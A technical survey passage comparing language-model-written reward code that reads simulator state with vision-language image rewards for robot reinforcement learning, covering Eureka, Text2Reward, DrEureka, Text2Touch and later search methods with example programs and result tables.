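# Simulator state or camera images as the input to automatically written rewards

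## What a reward function reads, and when it is needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program chooses an action, its surroundings change, and a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that its actions earn more reward over time. Roboticists train walking, grasping and other skills this way, mostly in physics simulators, which compute how bodies move and collide. A simulated robot can fail millions of times without damaging any hardware.

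Writing a reward function by hand is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% judged their own rewards sub-optimal. Language models can instead produce a reward from a sentence describing the task, and so can vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their rewards usually use different inputs. A language model typically writes a small program that reads exact quantities from the simulator, such as an object's position, while a vision-language model scores a camera image. Researchers disagree about which input is better, and much of the disagreement depends on which part of a training run has access to which information, and when.

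### State and observation

Take a robot arm at a table, with the instruction "pick up the cube and hold it at the marked spot". At any moment the scene is in some state, meaning the full set of variables that a physics simulator keeps about it: the position and orientation (together, the pose) of the arm and the cube, their velocities, the forces where they touch. In the usual formalism, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set it out, the learner finds itself in state S_t at time t, takes an action A_t, and gets back a reward R_{t+1} and a new state S_{t+1}. A policy is the learned rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

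G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

A physical robot does not have access to the state. It receives observations from its sensors, such as camera images or joint readings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish states from observations by using a partially observable Markov decision process, (S, A, θ, R, O, φ, γ, d₀). S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, and θ(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. R is the reward function, O is the set of possible observations, and φ(o|s) is the probability of observing o in state s. γ is the discount factor, and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. For a camera, the paper simplifies φ to a fixed map ψ, where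 ψ(s) is the picture the camera takes of state s. It also writes the reward as R(s), a number that depends only on the state.

A task is partially observable when observations do not determine the state. Two different states s₁ and s₂ can produce the same image, so that ψ(s₁) = ψ(s₂). In the cube task, for example, a still image does not show whether the arm is moving, and when the gripper blocks the camera's view, a firmly held cube can look like one that is about to slip.

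### From a sentence to a reward

Reward code is a program that computes the reward from named variables. In Eureka and Text2Reward, a language model writes this program from the task sentence and a description of the variables the simulator exposes. In Eureka, the description is an extract of the simulated environment's source code. Ma and colleagues think this is enough because any reward is a function of the environment's state and action variables, so the model only needs to see what those variables are. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the description is a compact outline that experts prepare in the style of Python classes. The simulator runs the finished program at every step of training, without the language model. The program doesn't have to recognise a cube, for example, because it receives the cube's position as three numbers.

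An embedding reward equals the similarity between a model's vector for an image or video and its vector for the task description. The usual model is CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that its makers trained on captioned images so that a picture and its matching caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. Rocamonde and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward:

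R(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / (‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖)

where l is the sentence, CLIP_L the text network and CLIP_I the image network. The sentence needs encoding only once, while the images need encoding throughout training. Nobody has to name a variable. Other camera-based rewards keep this input and change the computation. An image-preference reward is a model fitted to a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network on top of existing vision and language models. It takes two images of 512 × 512 pixels and a written goal and returns a single number.

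Formally, reward code and embedding rewards are both functions of the state, but a camera-based reward depends on the state only through ψ. If two states produce the same image, it must give both the same reward, however good its model is, whereas reward code can give them different rewards.

### The cube task, read both ways

The cube task is a standard exercise in ManiSkill, an open-source simulator for robot manipulation. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* places a red cube at random on a table and a goal, marked by a green sphere, at random on or above it. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 an earlier version of the task and printed the reward programs that came back. One of them, which GPT-4 wrote after seeing a worked example from a different task, looks like this in shortened form, with distances in metres and a small penalty on large movements left out:

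```
reward(state):
    if distance(cube position, goal position) <= 0.02
       and the joints are nearly still:
        return 2.25
    r = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(gripper position, cube position))
    if grasp_check(cube):
        r = r + 0.25
        r = r + 1 - tanh(5 * distance(cube position, goal position))
    return r
```

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows, so each distance term is largest when the distance is zero. A gripper hovering 10 centimetres from the cube earns about 0.54. Grasping the cube 20 centimetres from the goal earns about 1.49, and holding it still at the goal earns the full 2.25. Specialists call such a reward dense because the learner can increase it long before the first success. To compute it, the program needs the cube's pose, the goal position, the gripper's position, the joint speeds and whether the gripper has grasped the cube.

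A camera-based reward for the same task is shorter:

```
reward(image, sentence):
    return similarity(image_vector(image), text_vector(sentence))
```

A model that computes the reward from camera images receives a grid of pixels and the words "pick up the cube and hold it at the marked spot". ManiSkill's default camera for the task produces 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 whole numbers between 0 and 255. None of these numbers is labelled "cube", so the model has to infer from the pattern which pixels belong to the cube, how far the cube is from the goal and whether the fingers are holding it. A green sphere marks the goal, but ManiSkill's code puts it on a list of hidden objects and supplies the goal's coordinates as numbers. Anyone who wanted a camera-based reward for this task would first have to make the sphere visible.

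### Reward, policy and success test

At least three parts of a training run take in information about the scene: the reward function, the policy, and the test that decides whether training worked. The information may differ for each. ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building* lists the success condition, the observations and the dense reward as separate components of a simulated task, and marks the dense reward as optional.

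The reward and the policy most often have different inputs. In ManiSkill's cube task, the reward always reads the cube's pose from the simulator, but the policy gets that pose only if the user selects an observation mode that includes state. In a camera-only mode, the policy has to find the cube in the image. Genesis World's *Manipulation with two-stage training*, a worked example from another simulator's manual, trains two policies in turn. The "teacher" learns by reinforcement learning to line the gripper up with a box, using 14 exact numbers about the gripper and the box as input. A "student" network then learns to copy the teacher's actions from two 64 × 64 camera images and the gripper's own pose. The student is the one meant for deployment, and its training doesn't use the reward. A reward that reads simulator state can therefore help produce a policy that reads only what a real robot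 can sense.

Xie and colleagues did not use a student policy. Their policy for the cube task took the cube's pose from the simulator as input, so when they moved it to a physical arm, they had to replace that pose with one that perception software computed from a depth camera. This kind of replacement is called estimated state. Only the policy needed it, because the reward program was no longer in use after training.

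The success test is the easiest of the three to overlook because it often looks like the reward. Ma and colleagues formalise it as a fitness function F that scores finished policies. If A(R) is the policy that training produces under reward R, automatic reward design is the task of finding the R that maximises F(A(R)). The designer can learn about F only by submitting policies to be scored. R and F differ even in the cube example, where GPT-4's program treats the cube as placed when it is within 2 centimetres of the goal, while the default tolerance in ManiSkill's own success test is 2.5 centimetres.

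The test can also use a different kind of input from the reward. Xie and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with reward code that reads state, but no ready-made test existed for skills such as a backflip, so they watched videos of 100 attempts per task and agreed on which had succeeded. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) does the reverse. It trains policies inside learned world models, which are networks that generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and scores the generated frames with several image-based rewards. It then evaluates every policy with a conventional simulator's success test, which reads state. Some projects use two tests. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report the simulator's yes-or-no success signal and a vision-language model's five-point rating of how well a video of the behaviour matches the instruction.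 The success signal covers only whether the robot finished the task, while the rating also covers how it did so.

| | During training | During use on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | State | Does not run |
| Embedding reward | Images, plus the task sentence | Does not run |
| Policy | State, images or both | Sensor data only: images, joint readings, or state estimated from them |
| Success test | Usually state; otherwise people or a model watching video | People or a model watching, or instruments; no simulator state exists |

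The last column applies to a policy that has finished learning. If a robot keeps learning after deployment, or does all its learning then, the reward function must also run on the robot, using the inputs available there.

### Privileged relative to what?

Privileged information is available during training but not when the robot is in use, so whether a variable is privileged depends on the robot's sensors. Simulator state can also include variables that the robot can measure, although people in the field often use "state" and "privileged" as synonyms. ManiSkill's *Observation* describes its state mode as usually containing privileged information such as object poses. The mode also contains joint positions and velocities, which real arms measure with sensors in their joints. The page classes these as proprioception, the robot's sense of its own body, and ManiSkill supplies them in the camera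 modes too.

Some of the inputs to GPT-4's cube program are easier to get on a real robot than others. A real arm measures its joint speeds and can calculate the gripper's position from its joint angles and the known lengths of its parts. The person giving the instruction can supply the goal position. But a real robot has no direct readout of the cube's pose, according to the Genesis World manual.

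The grasp check falls in between. RoboVerse's *ManiSkill ↔ MetaSim / SAPIEN3 integration (native 1:1)*, a note on porting these tasks to another framework, indicates that the check uses contact forces in simulation. Many grippers have no sensor for those forces. A comment in ManiSkill's code mentions that some people instead check whether a real gripper can close fully. If it cannot, something is probably between the fingers, but the check does not identify what. Touch sensors on the hand would measure contact directly, and tracking markers on the cube would make its pose measurable. Only two of the five things the program reads are privileged on a typical arm, and one of them, the grasp check, has a rough substitute.

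A system called a simulator may not provide a state to read, either. *WorldGym* (2025), which also uses a video-generating model in place of a physics simulator, points out that conventional simulators can easily compute a reward from the relative locations of objects, but generated video does not provide those locations. It instead shows frames to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot succeeded.

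### Three positions

The argument for reward code that reads simulator state is that the reward is needed only during training, so there is no reason to give up exact variables when training happens in a physics simulator. The argument for camera-based rewards is that images are available wherever there is a camera, and that an image can show whether a goal has been reached even when nobody can write the goal as a condition on variables. The argument for reward code that reads estimated state is that the program is worth keeping, and that perception software can estimate its variables outside a simulator if the designer accepts some error.

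Proponents of the two inputs disagree first about where training will take place. *GoalLadder* (2025), which favours vision-language models, says it is unclear how well methods based on reward code would transfer to real-world environments. The answer depends a good deal on whether only the finished policy has to transfer or the reward does too. They also disagree about which goals can be captured by a list of variables and which by a picture, and about how much harm results when the policy cannot observe what is being rewarded or the reward function fails to detect it. The remaining question, which is empirical, is which input produces better policies for the same task and training method.

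## The case for reward code that reads simulator state

The reward is used only during training, so it can rely on simulator state even though the policy must later work with real sensors. A physics simulator already computes a cube's exact pose in order to move it, and reward code can read that pose directly. Inferring the pose from a camera image would add error to the training signal without making the trained policy any easier to deploy.

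Reward code also takes little compute to run. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained each of their final policies for a robot hand over 8 billion simulated steps. A camera-based reward that scored every step would have to render 8 billion images and run a neural network on each one, whereas reward code does a few lines of arithmetic on numbers already in memory. The code is also precise enough to detect whether a cube is 2 or 3 centimetres from its goal, even when the gripper hides the cube from every camera. And people can read the code, which helps when a robot learns the wrong thing.

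### How Eureka searches for a reward

Most later work in this line builds on Eureka or competes with it. A script extracts only the part of the simulator's source code that computes the observations, leaving out any existing reward. Ma and colleagues did this partly so that the text would fit into the language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They also wanted to avoid revealing the simulator's internal details, so that the same prompt would work with other simulators.

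The search then runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. The prompt forbids any input that does not appear in the extract, and asks for each component of the reward separately as well as the total.
2. The system discards programs that crash. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. It trains a fresh policy with each working program and scores the policies with the fitness function.
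4. It takes the best program of the round and writes a report on its training. The report lists the value of every reward component, and of the fitness function, at intervals during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the program and the report and writes 16 new versions. The prompt includes advice on reading the numbers: if a component hardly changes during training, for example, the learner cannot optimise it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it.

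A run lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, so each task involved up to 400 programs and nearly as many training runs. One five-round run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. That is practical only because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors, which can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, from a cart balancing a pole to pairs of humanlike hands. They compared its rewards with those that came with the tasks, written by the researchers who had designed them. They report that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their breakdown, Eureka matched or beat the researchers' rewards on all 9 of the simulator's original tasks and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks. That makes 24 of 29,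 or 83%, so the reported figure appears to count ties as wins.

Ma and colleagues kept learning-algorithm settings that the benchmark's makers had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its programs from hundreds of candidates using the same measure that decided the comparison.

When GPT-4 received only the overall fitness score, without the written report on components, average performance on the original Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger on tasks with more variables. Named components therefore have an advantage over a single similarity score from an image model, which can't show that the hand has learned to reach the object but not to turn it.

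### A rotation reward, variable by variable

The main example in the Eureka paper is a reward for a simulated hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. With its names kept and its syntax simplified, the improved version reads:

```
reward(object_rot, goal_rot, object_angvel, object_pos, fingertip_pos):
    rot_diff  = |dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1| / 2
    rotation  = exp(-30 * rot_diff)

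    nearest   = smallest distance from a fingertip to object_pos
    closeness = exp(-10 * nearest)

    speed     = length(object_angvel)
    penalty   = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5))  if speed > 0.5, else 0

    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
```

The variables `object_rot` and `goal_rot` hold the object's current and target orientations as quaternions, which are lists of four numbers that encode an orientation. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle the object still has to turn. When θ is 0, `rot_diff` is 0 and the rotation term is 1. The term is about 0.94 at 10 degrees, 0.60 at 30 degrees and 0.01 at 90 degrees, so the learner gets a strong signal near the target and almost none far from it.

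The next two variables, `object_pos` and `fingertip_pos`, give the positions of the object and of each fingertip. The reward increases as the nearest fingertip gets closer to the object, which discourages the hand from letting go. The last variable, `object_angvel`, is the object's angular velocity, and GPT-4 added a penalty on it to keep the spin steady. As in the cube program, the privileged variables are the object's position, orientation and spin.

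The program contains two mistakes. Every orientation has two quaternions, q and −q, whose four components have opposite signs. If the simulator stores the object's orientation with the opposite sign from the goal's, the sum is −1, `rot_diff` is 1, and a perfectly oriented object gets a rotation term near zero. The penalty also shrinks as the object spins faster, when it should grow. It jumps to 1 just above the threshold of 0.5 radians per second and falls to less than 0.01 at 1.5 radians per second.

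Neither error stopped training. The paper's appendix logs two rounds on the same task, starting from a simpler program that had only the rotation term and the same sign problem. At its best, the resulting policy averaged 9.29 targets in a row. GPT-4 read the report and added a penalty "for large angular velocities" with the same reversed exponent, and the score rose to 10.43. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference may be luck. Still, the log shows why Eureka needs so many candidates. Eureka selects programs by the policies they produce, and a program can do well for reasons other than the ones its author gave. Someone with the right mathematics can at least find the faults in readable code, whereas there is no comparable line to inspect when CLIP gives a bad picture a high score.

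### The fitness function reads state too

Eureka's fitness function also depends on simulator state. Its scores determine which candidate wins each round, appear in the written report to GPT-4, and provide the final result. People wrote a version for each of the 29 tasks, and every version reads variables from the simulator. For opening a cabinet, it checks whether the drawer's position exceeds 0.39. For turning an object, it counts how many times in a row the remaining angle drops below 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). For a four-legged robot, it adds up the velocity errors and reverses the sign. If an image model replaced the reward program, the search would still use exact simulator state to choose among candidates.

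The fitness function can also fail to measure whether the task was done. One two-handed task is to pour water, simulated by many small balls, from a kettle into a bucket. The function checks only whether the kettle's spout is within 0.05 metres of the bucket. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human-written reward for this task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%, but this is only how often the spout got that close. From this and similar cases, they suspect that human designers usually know which state variables matter but are less good at combining them. This favours state variables as an input, since people can list the relevant ones even when they can't write the formula.

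Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, consider Eureka's main limitation to be its dependence on a human-made fitness function. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and the task instead of source code. Language models write candidate rewards, then write performance measures and apply them to logs of the states, actions and observations from training. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, although the average candidate failed and they needed many runs to find good ones. LEARN-Opt's performance measures still need numerical logs and a description of what each number means.

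A person can also take over part of the job. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report with a person's plain-language comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They then showed 20 other people videos of this runner and the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the runner developed with the person's comments, although it was slower. The drawback was a much smaller search, with one candidate per round instead of 16.

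### Text2Reward and the real arm

Text2Reward relies less on search. GPT-4 writes a single program from the class-style outline of the environment, a list of useful mathematical functions and, in some experiments, one worked example from a similar task. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward "does not need to handle perception".

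Text2Reward tested generated rewards on 17 manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill2 and MetaWorld simulated environments. On 13 tasks, they led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of expert-written rewards. On 4 of the 17, they beat the expert-written rewards on either success rate or learning speed. Reward code can also use state more complex than a few coordinates. ManiSkill2 represents the surface of an office chair as a cloud of points, because no single point describes the chair well, and GPT-4's programs could compute distances to the whole cloud. Language to Rewards, an earlier system that fills in hand-written reward templates, could not do this.

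When the first reward program failed, people watched a video of the trained policy and described the problem. They could also see the learning curve, but not the code. For stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 was given a worked example, and helped less when it was not.

Xie and colleagues then moved two policies, one for picking up cubes and one for stacking them, to a physical Franka Panda arm. The Segment Anything Model, a neural network that outlines objects in images, found each cube in the camera picture. Software combined the outlines with distances from a depth camera to get a partial cloud of points on each cube's surface, then estimated the cube's pose from those points. Xie and colleagues report that both tasks worked after minor calibration and some random noise during training. They present the result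 as a demonstration, with key frames and videos. Only the policy used the estimated pose, so an error in it could disturb the robot's movements without affecting what the robot had learned.

### Teacher-student transfer

Estimating every variable that the policy used in simulation is one way to get it onto a robot. The more common way is to train a policy that never needs those variables. This is teacher-student transfer, the method in Genesis World's example with the box, where a student with only sensor data copies a teacher that learned from privileged information. In its simplest form, the student adjusts itself to make the following error small:

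L = average over steps of ‖ student(oₜ) − teacher(sₜ) ‖²

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and sₜ is the underlying state. The simulator can supply both at the same time, which a real workshop cannot.

*PTLD* (2026), a paper on robot hands with touch sensors, describes the usual training arrangement, in which the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken. The student therefore encounters the situations its own mistakes create and learns to recover from them. It would rarely see those situations if a skilled teacher controlled the robot.

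This recipe is widely used. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) applies it to a walking robot that handles objects. The teacher receives information that no sensor on the robot measures, while the student gets joint readings, joystick commands and depth images. The student is trained both to copy the teacher and to earn reward, and the weight on reward rises to 90% for the last 20,000 iterations. *LUCID* (2026), a system for dexterous hands, also starts with mostly imitation and shifts towards reward. In both cases the reward function still runs while the student learns, but this learning happens in the simulator, so the reward function can still read exact state.

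Privileged information can also help without a teacher. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from the current situation. The policy is then updated according to whether its actions turned out better than predicted. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, describes a design that gives the critic the full simulator state but limits the policy to observations available at deployment. The robot never runs the critic, so the critic, like the reward, can use information the robot won't have.

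*ReDOA* (2026) moves the copying step out of the simulator. Its teacher learns in simulation from object poses, then performs the task on a real robot, and the student learns from camera images of those performances. The real robot needs object poses during the recordings, but not afterwards. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) skips the teacher and trains the camera policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, partly because students can fail when the teacher acts on information their sensors don't reveal. The reward can still read simulator state even though the policy learns from images.

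### DrEureka: what the reward leaves behind

Transfer also has to deal with differences in physics, because friction, motor strength and weight in the simulator never quite match the real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested having a language model handle these differences as well as write the reward. With a reward from the original method, Eureka, a four-legged robot walked in simulation, but the physical robot's speed was 0.0 metres per second.

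Ma and colleagues attribute this to the search for the highest simulated score, which favours policies that over-exert the motors or move unnaturally. DrEureka therefore adds a safety instruction for smooth, stable movement to the task sentence, so that GPT-4 includes terms such as a penalty on motor torque in the reward from the start. They prefer this to adding such terms by hand later, because too large a penalty can leave the robot too cautious to do anything.

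The second part of the method is domain randomisation, which trains the policy under many slightly different versions of the physics so that one is more likely to resemble the real world. To set the ranges, DrEureka first tests the policy from the reward search with one physical parameter changed at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that parameter. Given these limits, GPT-4 selects which parameters to vary and a range for each. For one walking policy, it selected only the lower half of the allowed range for bounciness, with the stated reason that the task was not about bouncing. GPT-4 generates 16 such configurations, and the system trains a new policy under each.

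A Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to walk down a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. Forward walking used teacher-student training, in which the student could use only the robot's own sensors.

| Reward and randomised physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward, human ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka reward, none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka reward, none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
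| DrEureka reward, human ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka reward, GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka reward, GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, because neither policy trained with randomised physics. The safety terms therefore account for most of the difference between a robot that cannot walk and one that can. The designer discards the reward program after training and it doesn't run on the robot, but the policy keeps any behaviour that the program failed to discourage in simulation.

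The average of the 16 configurations is the fairer number to compare with the human design. Ma and colleagues could not tell in simulation which configuration was best, since each policy had trained on its own version of the physics, so they tested all 16 on the real robot. Without the limits from the one-at-a-time test, 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily that Ma and colleagues scored them as zero, and many triggered the motors' power protection immediately.

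A second experiment shows a wider gap between the information used in training and the information used on the robot. A low-cost robot hand had to turn a cube in its grip as far as possible in 20 seconds. The policy received 16 joint angles and their recent history, but never the cube's position or orientation, which the simulator had throughout training. On the real hand, the human-designed set-up turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's best policy turned it by 9.39 radians, and its average policy by 4.67. The average policy dropped the cube after 16 seconds, while the human-designed one held it for the full 20.

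### Text2Touch: a student that works by touch

Field and colleagues took the separation further. Their robot, a four-fingered Allegro Hand, had to turn an object about a chosen axis while keeping it off the palm, which faced up or down. The fingertips carried TacTip sensors, which detect contact by filming the inside of a soft skin. The teacher received the object's pose and velocity, while the student received only joint readings and touch.

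With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models that Field and colleagues tried produced a reward that led to even a fifth of a rotation. The simulated environment had more than 70 variables, while Eureka's examples had around 10, and the models kept inventing names or mixing up types. With two changes, the best reward from each model gave more than five rotations per episode. The models received a function header that listed every available variable and its type, and they could also set the size of the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object. Eureka adds a bonus of fixed size, which can be far too large or too small for the rest of a generated reward.

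The search was smaller than Eureka's, with five rounds of four programs, each tested in a short training run of 150 million steps. The best programs then got the full 8 billion steps. They used 5 to 12 of the variables and were 24 to 43 lines long, compared with 66 variables and 111 lines for the human-written reward.

Field and colleagues trained students with three of the rewards written by language models and with the human-written one, then ran them on the real hand without further tuning. They tested the students on ten household objects, three axes and both palm directions.

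| Author of the reward | Simulation, teacher: rotations | Real hand, student: rotations | Real hand: seconds before the attempt ended (maximum 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.92 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

All three generated rewards beat the human one on the real hand, the best by 38% in rotations and 25% in time. Performance drops sharply from simulation for all four rewards, partly because the simulation results come from a teacher that knows the object's pose and the real ones from a student that doesn't, on different objects. The change in ranking is more awkward for the method, because DeepSeek-R1's reward was the weakest of the three generated rewards in simulation and the strongest in reality. A fitness function that reads exact state measures simulated performance exactly,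 but it may be a poor predictor of performance on the robot when the differences are this small.

Field and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis based on the results and on watching the hand. The simulator treats fingertips as rigid, so simulated contact is abrupt, while the real sensors are soft and give a smooth signal. Policies trained with the generated rewards learned to move fast and react to tiny changes in contact. In simulation that sometimes made them drop the object, but on the real hand it may have let them notice a slip early and regrip.

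### Better search over the same variables

Work in 2026 has mostly improved the search for reward programs. Eureka keeps only the best program from each round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every attempt in a tree, in which each branch is a series of revisions. It chooses which branch to extend using Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method from game-playing programs that favors branches that have done well and branches that have rarely been tried. The language model then revises the program by changing its structure or its weights, borrowing parts from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, reasoning over the branch's history, or trying something deliberately different.

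With GPT-4o and a budget of 80 programs each, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven Isaac Gym tasks and Eureka averaged 2.00. A score of 0 matches training on the fitness function alone, and 1 matches training on the expert reward. The gap was wider with the smaller GPT-4o mini, where RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. RF-Agent is still given the part of the source code that computes observations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the number of training runs needed.

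Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, change what the search keeps. Their system stores separate reward components, called modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite single modules. The weights depend partly on the model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's value followed the policy's performance in earlier training. If a round produces nothing close to the best result so far, the system goes back to the previous set of modules. Liu and colleagues report that the system beat the best competing method by 25.2% on seven tasks they label locomotion and by 6.6% on ten manipulation tasks.

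The larger figure depends heavily on one task, opening a cabinet. The expert reward scores only 0.11 there, against 0.04 for training on the fitness function alone, and dividing by that small difference turns MLREF's success rate of 0.997 into a normalised score of almost 14. On the other six tasks, the same formula gives averages of about 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. MLREF's clearest benefit is steadier progress from round to round. MLREF also depends on the language model. With GPT-4o in place of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it kept only 40.9% of its performance on three test tasks.

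Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, try to avoid the large search by treating a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. They study small grid worlds in which an agent must, for instance, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two faults were most common in the programs Claude Haiku wrote. Some programs misread the variables, and others gave a bonus at every step, so the agent could collect more reward by lingering than by finishing. After a short trial run, automatic checks look for signs of trouble and the model gets a written diagnosis. On one key-and-door task, success rose from 2.3% with no added reward to 97.6%, using one to four calls to the model per reward. When the model was given only the performance figures, success was 68.6%.

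All three methods assume named variables. MLREF begins by extracting their names, types and shapes from the environment's code. Wang and colleagues supply the agent's position and what it is carrying, and say they make no claim about rewards from raw pixels. In their grid worlds the policy sees only a 7 × 7 patch of nearby cells, so there too the reward has information that the policy lacks. *R2E* (2026) divides the search among three roles for the language model and keeps a shared pool of the best rewards. It lists when to stop searching as an open problem. Better search has made good reward programs easier to find, but the simulator must still expose as much state as before.

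### Tasks that simulators model badly

One objection is that exact state variables are of little use if the simulator gets the physics wrong. Soft objects are hard to simulate because they deform, and contact forces are hard because they depend on tiny details of the two surfaces.

Supporters of this approach reply that a simulation can be wrong and still be useful if the policy trains on enough variation. To make the point, Ma and colleagues had the Go1 balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball, which Isaac Gym cannot model faithfully because the real ball bounces and changes shape. DrEureka wrote the reward and the randomised physics. In simulation, the policy stayed up for an average of 10.7 seconds under deliberately difficult conditions. On a real ball in the laboratory, it lasted 15.4 seconds, with the robot loosely strapped to a person for safety. Outdoors, with its speed limited,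 it kept going for more than four minutes on grass, pavements and wooden bridges, and coped when people kicked the ball or let air out of it.

Designers can also narrow the gap. LUCID adjusts the simulated joints to match measurements of the real ones and adds realistic noise to the simulated depth cameras. Text2Touch is further evidence that a policy trained with crude contact physics can work on a real hand, though Field and colleagues still list contact as a weakness and suggest using soft-body simulators to address it.

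The yoga ball is a favourable case in that the robot had to withstand the ball's deformation but never had to produce a particular one. In shirt folding, the shape of the cloth is the goal. Teacher-student transfer also requires more of the simulator than a reward does. PTLD points out that the simulator must model both the privileged state and the robot's sensors, because the student learns from simulated sensor readings. ReDOA avoids simulating the sensors by recording real images, but it needs object poses on the real robot for a while.

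Defenders of reward code can add that bad physics damages any reward computed in the same simulator. If a simulated ball bounces wrongly, a camera-based reward scores images of that wrong bounce, and the images may not look real either. Defenders can conclude that poor simulation is a reason to train elsewhere rather than to prefer images inside the simulator. But this defense stops working once training moves elsewhere. Cardenoso and Caarls observe that when state transitions and rewards come from the real world, there may be no source code to give the language model.

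## The case for rewards computed from images

A reward computed from images takes a picture and a sentence as input, and needs no source code or list of variables. Any robot with a camera can supply the picture, in a kitchen as well as in a simulator. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) describes difficulties with reward code in two settings. In a simulator, the variables are available, but it is hard to write code that decides from them whether an agent has, say, built a house. In the real world, the designer has only observations to compute the reward from.

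Images also capture scenes that are hard to describe with a short list of variables. A cube's pose takes six or seven numbers, but the simulated cloth in one of the experiments below is a mesh of 1,600 points, and someone has to specify for a reward program which points matter for a particular fold. An image of the cloth shows the fold directly.

A person can set a new task by writing a sentence that describes it. Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents that each handle a family of goals, such as finding, lifting or moving a named object in a simulated house, and tested them on goals left out of training. They did not write a separate reward for any of these goals.

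An image reward can also work without a hand-written fitness function like Eureka's. Rocamonde and colleagues had no such function for most of the poses they taught a simulated humanoid. They kept the saved policy that earned the highest image reward, and a person then judged it.

Even if a robot needs its reward only during training, an image reward lets the designer choose whether to train it in simulation or in the real world. Supporters also expect image rewards to improve as newer vision-language models replace older ones, without any work on the rewards themselves.

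### CLIP rewards and the baseline sentence

The basic embedding reward, the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the sentence and the image, is simpler to write once both vectors have length 1. With **g** for the goal sentence and **s** for the image, it is their dot product:

R = **s** · **g**

This formula is weak because **s** encodes everything in the picture. The floor, the lighting and the robot's colour all change the angle, although they don't affect whether the robot is kneeling. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene with no goal achieved. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline sentence is "a humanoid robot". If **b** is its vector, the step from **b** to **g** should represent kneeling and little else.

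Their technique, goal-baseline regularisation, draws the line L through **b** and **g** and moves the image vector some of the way towards the nearest point on that line:

R_reg = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj_L(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g** ‖²

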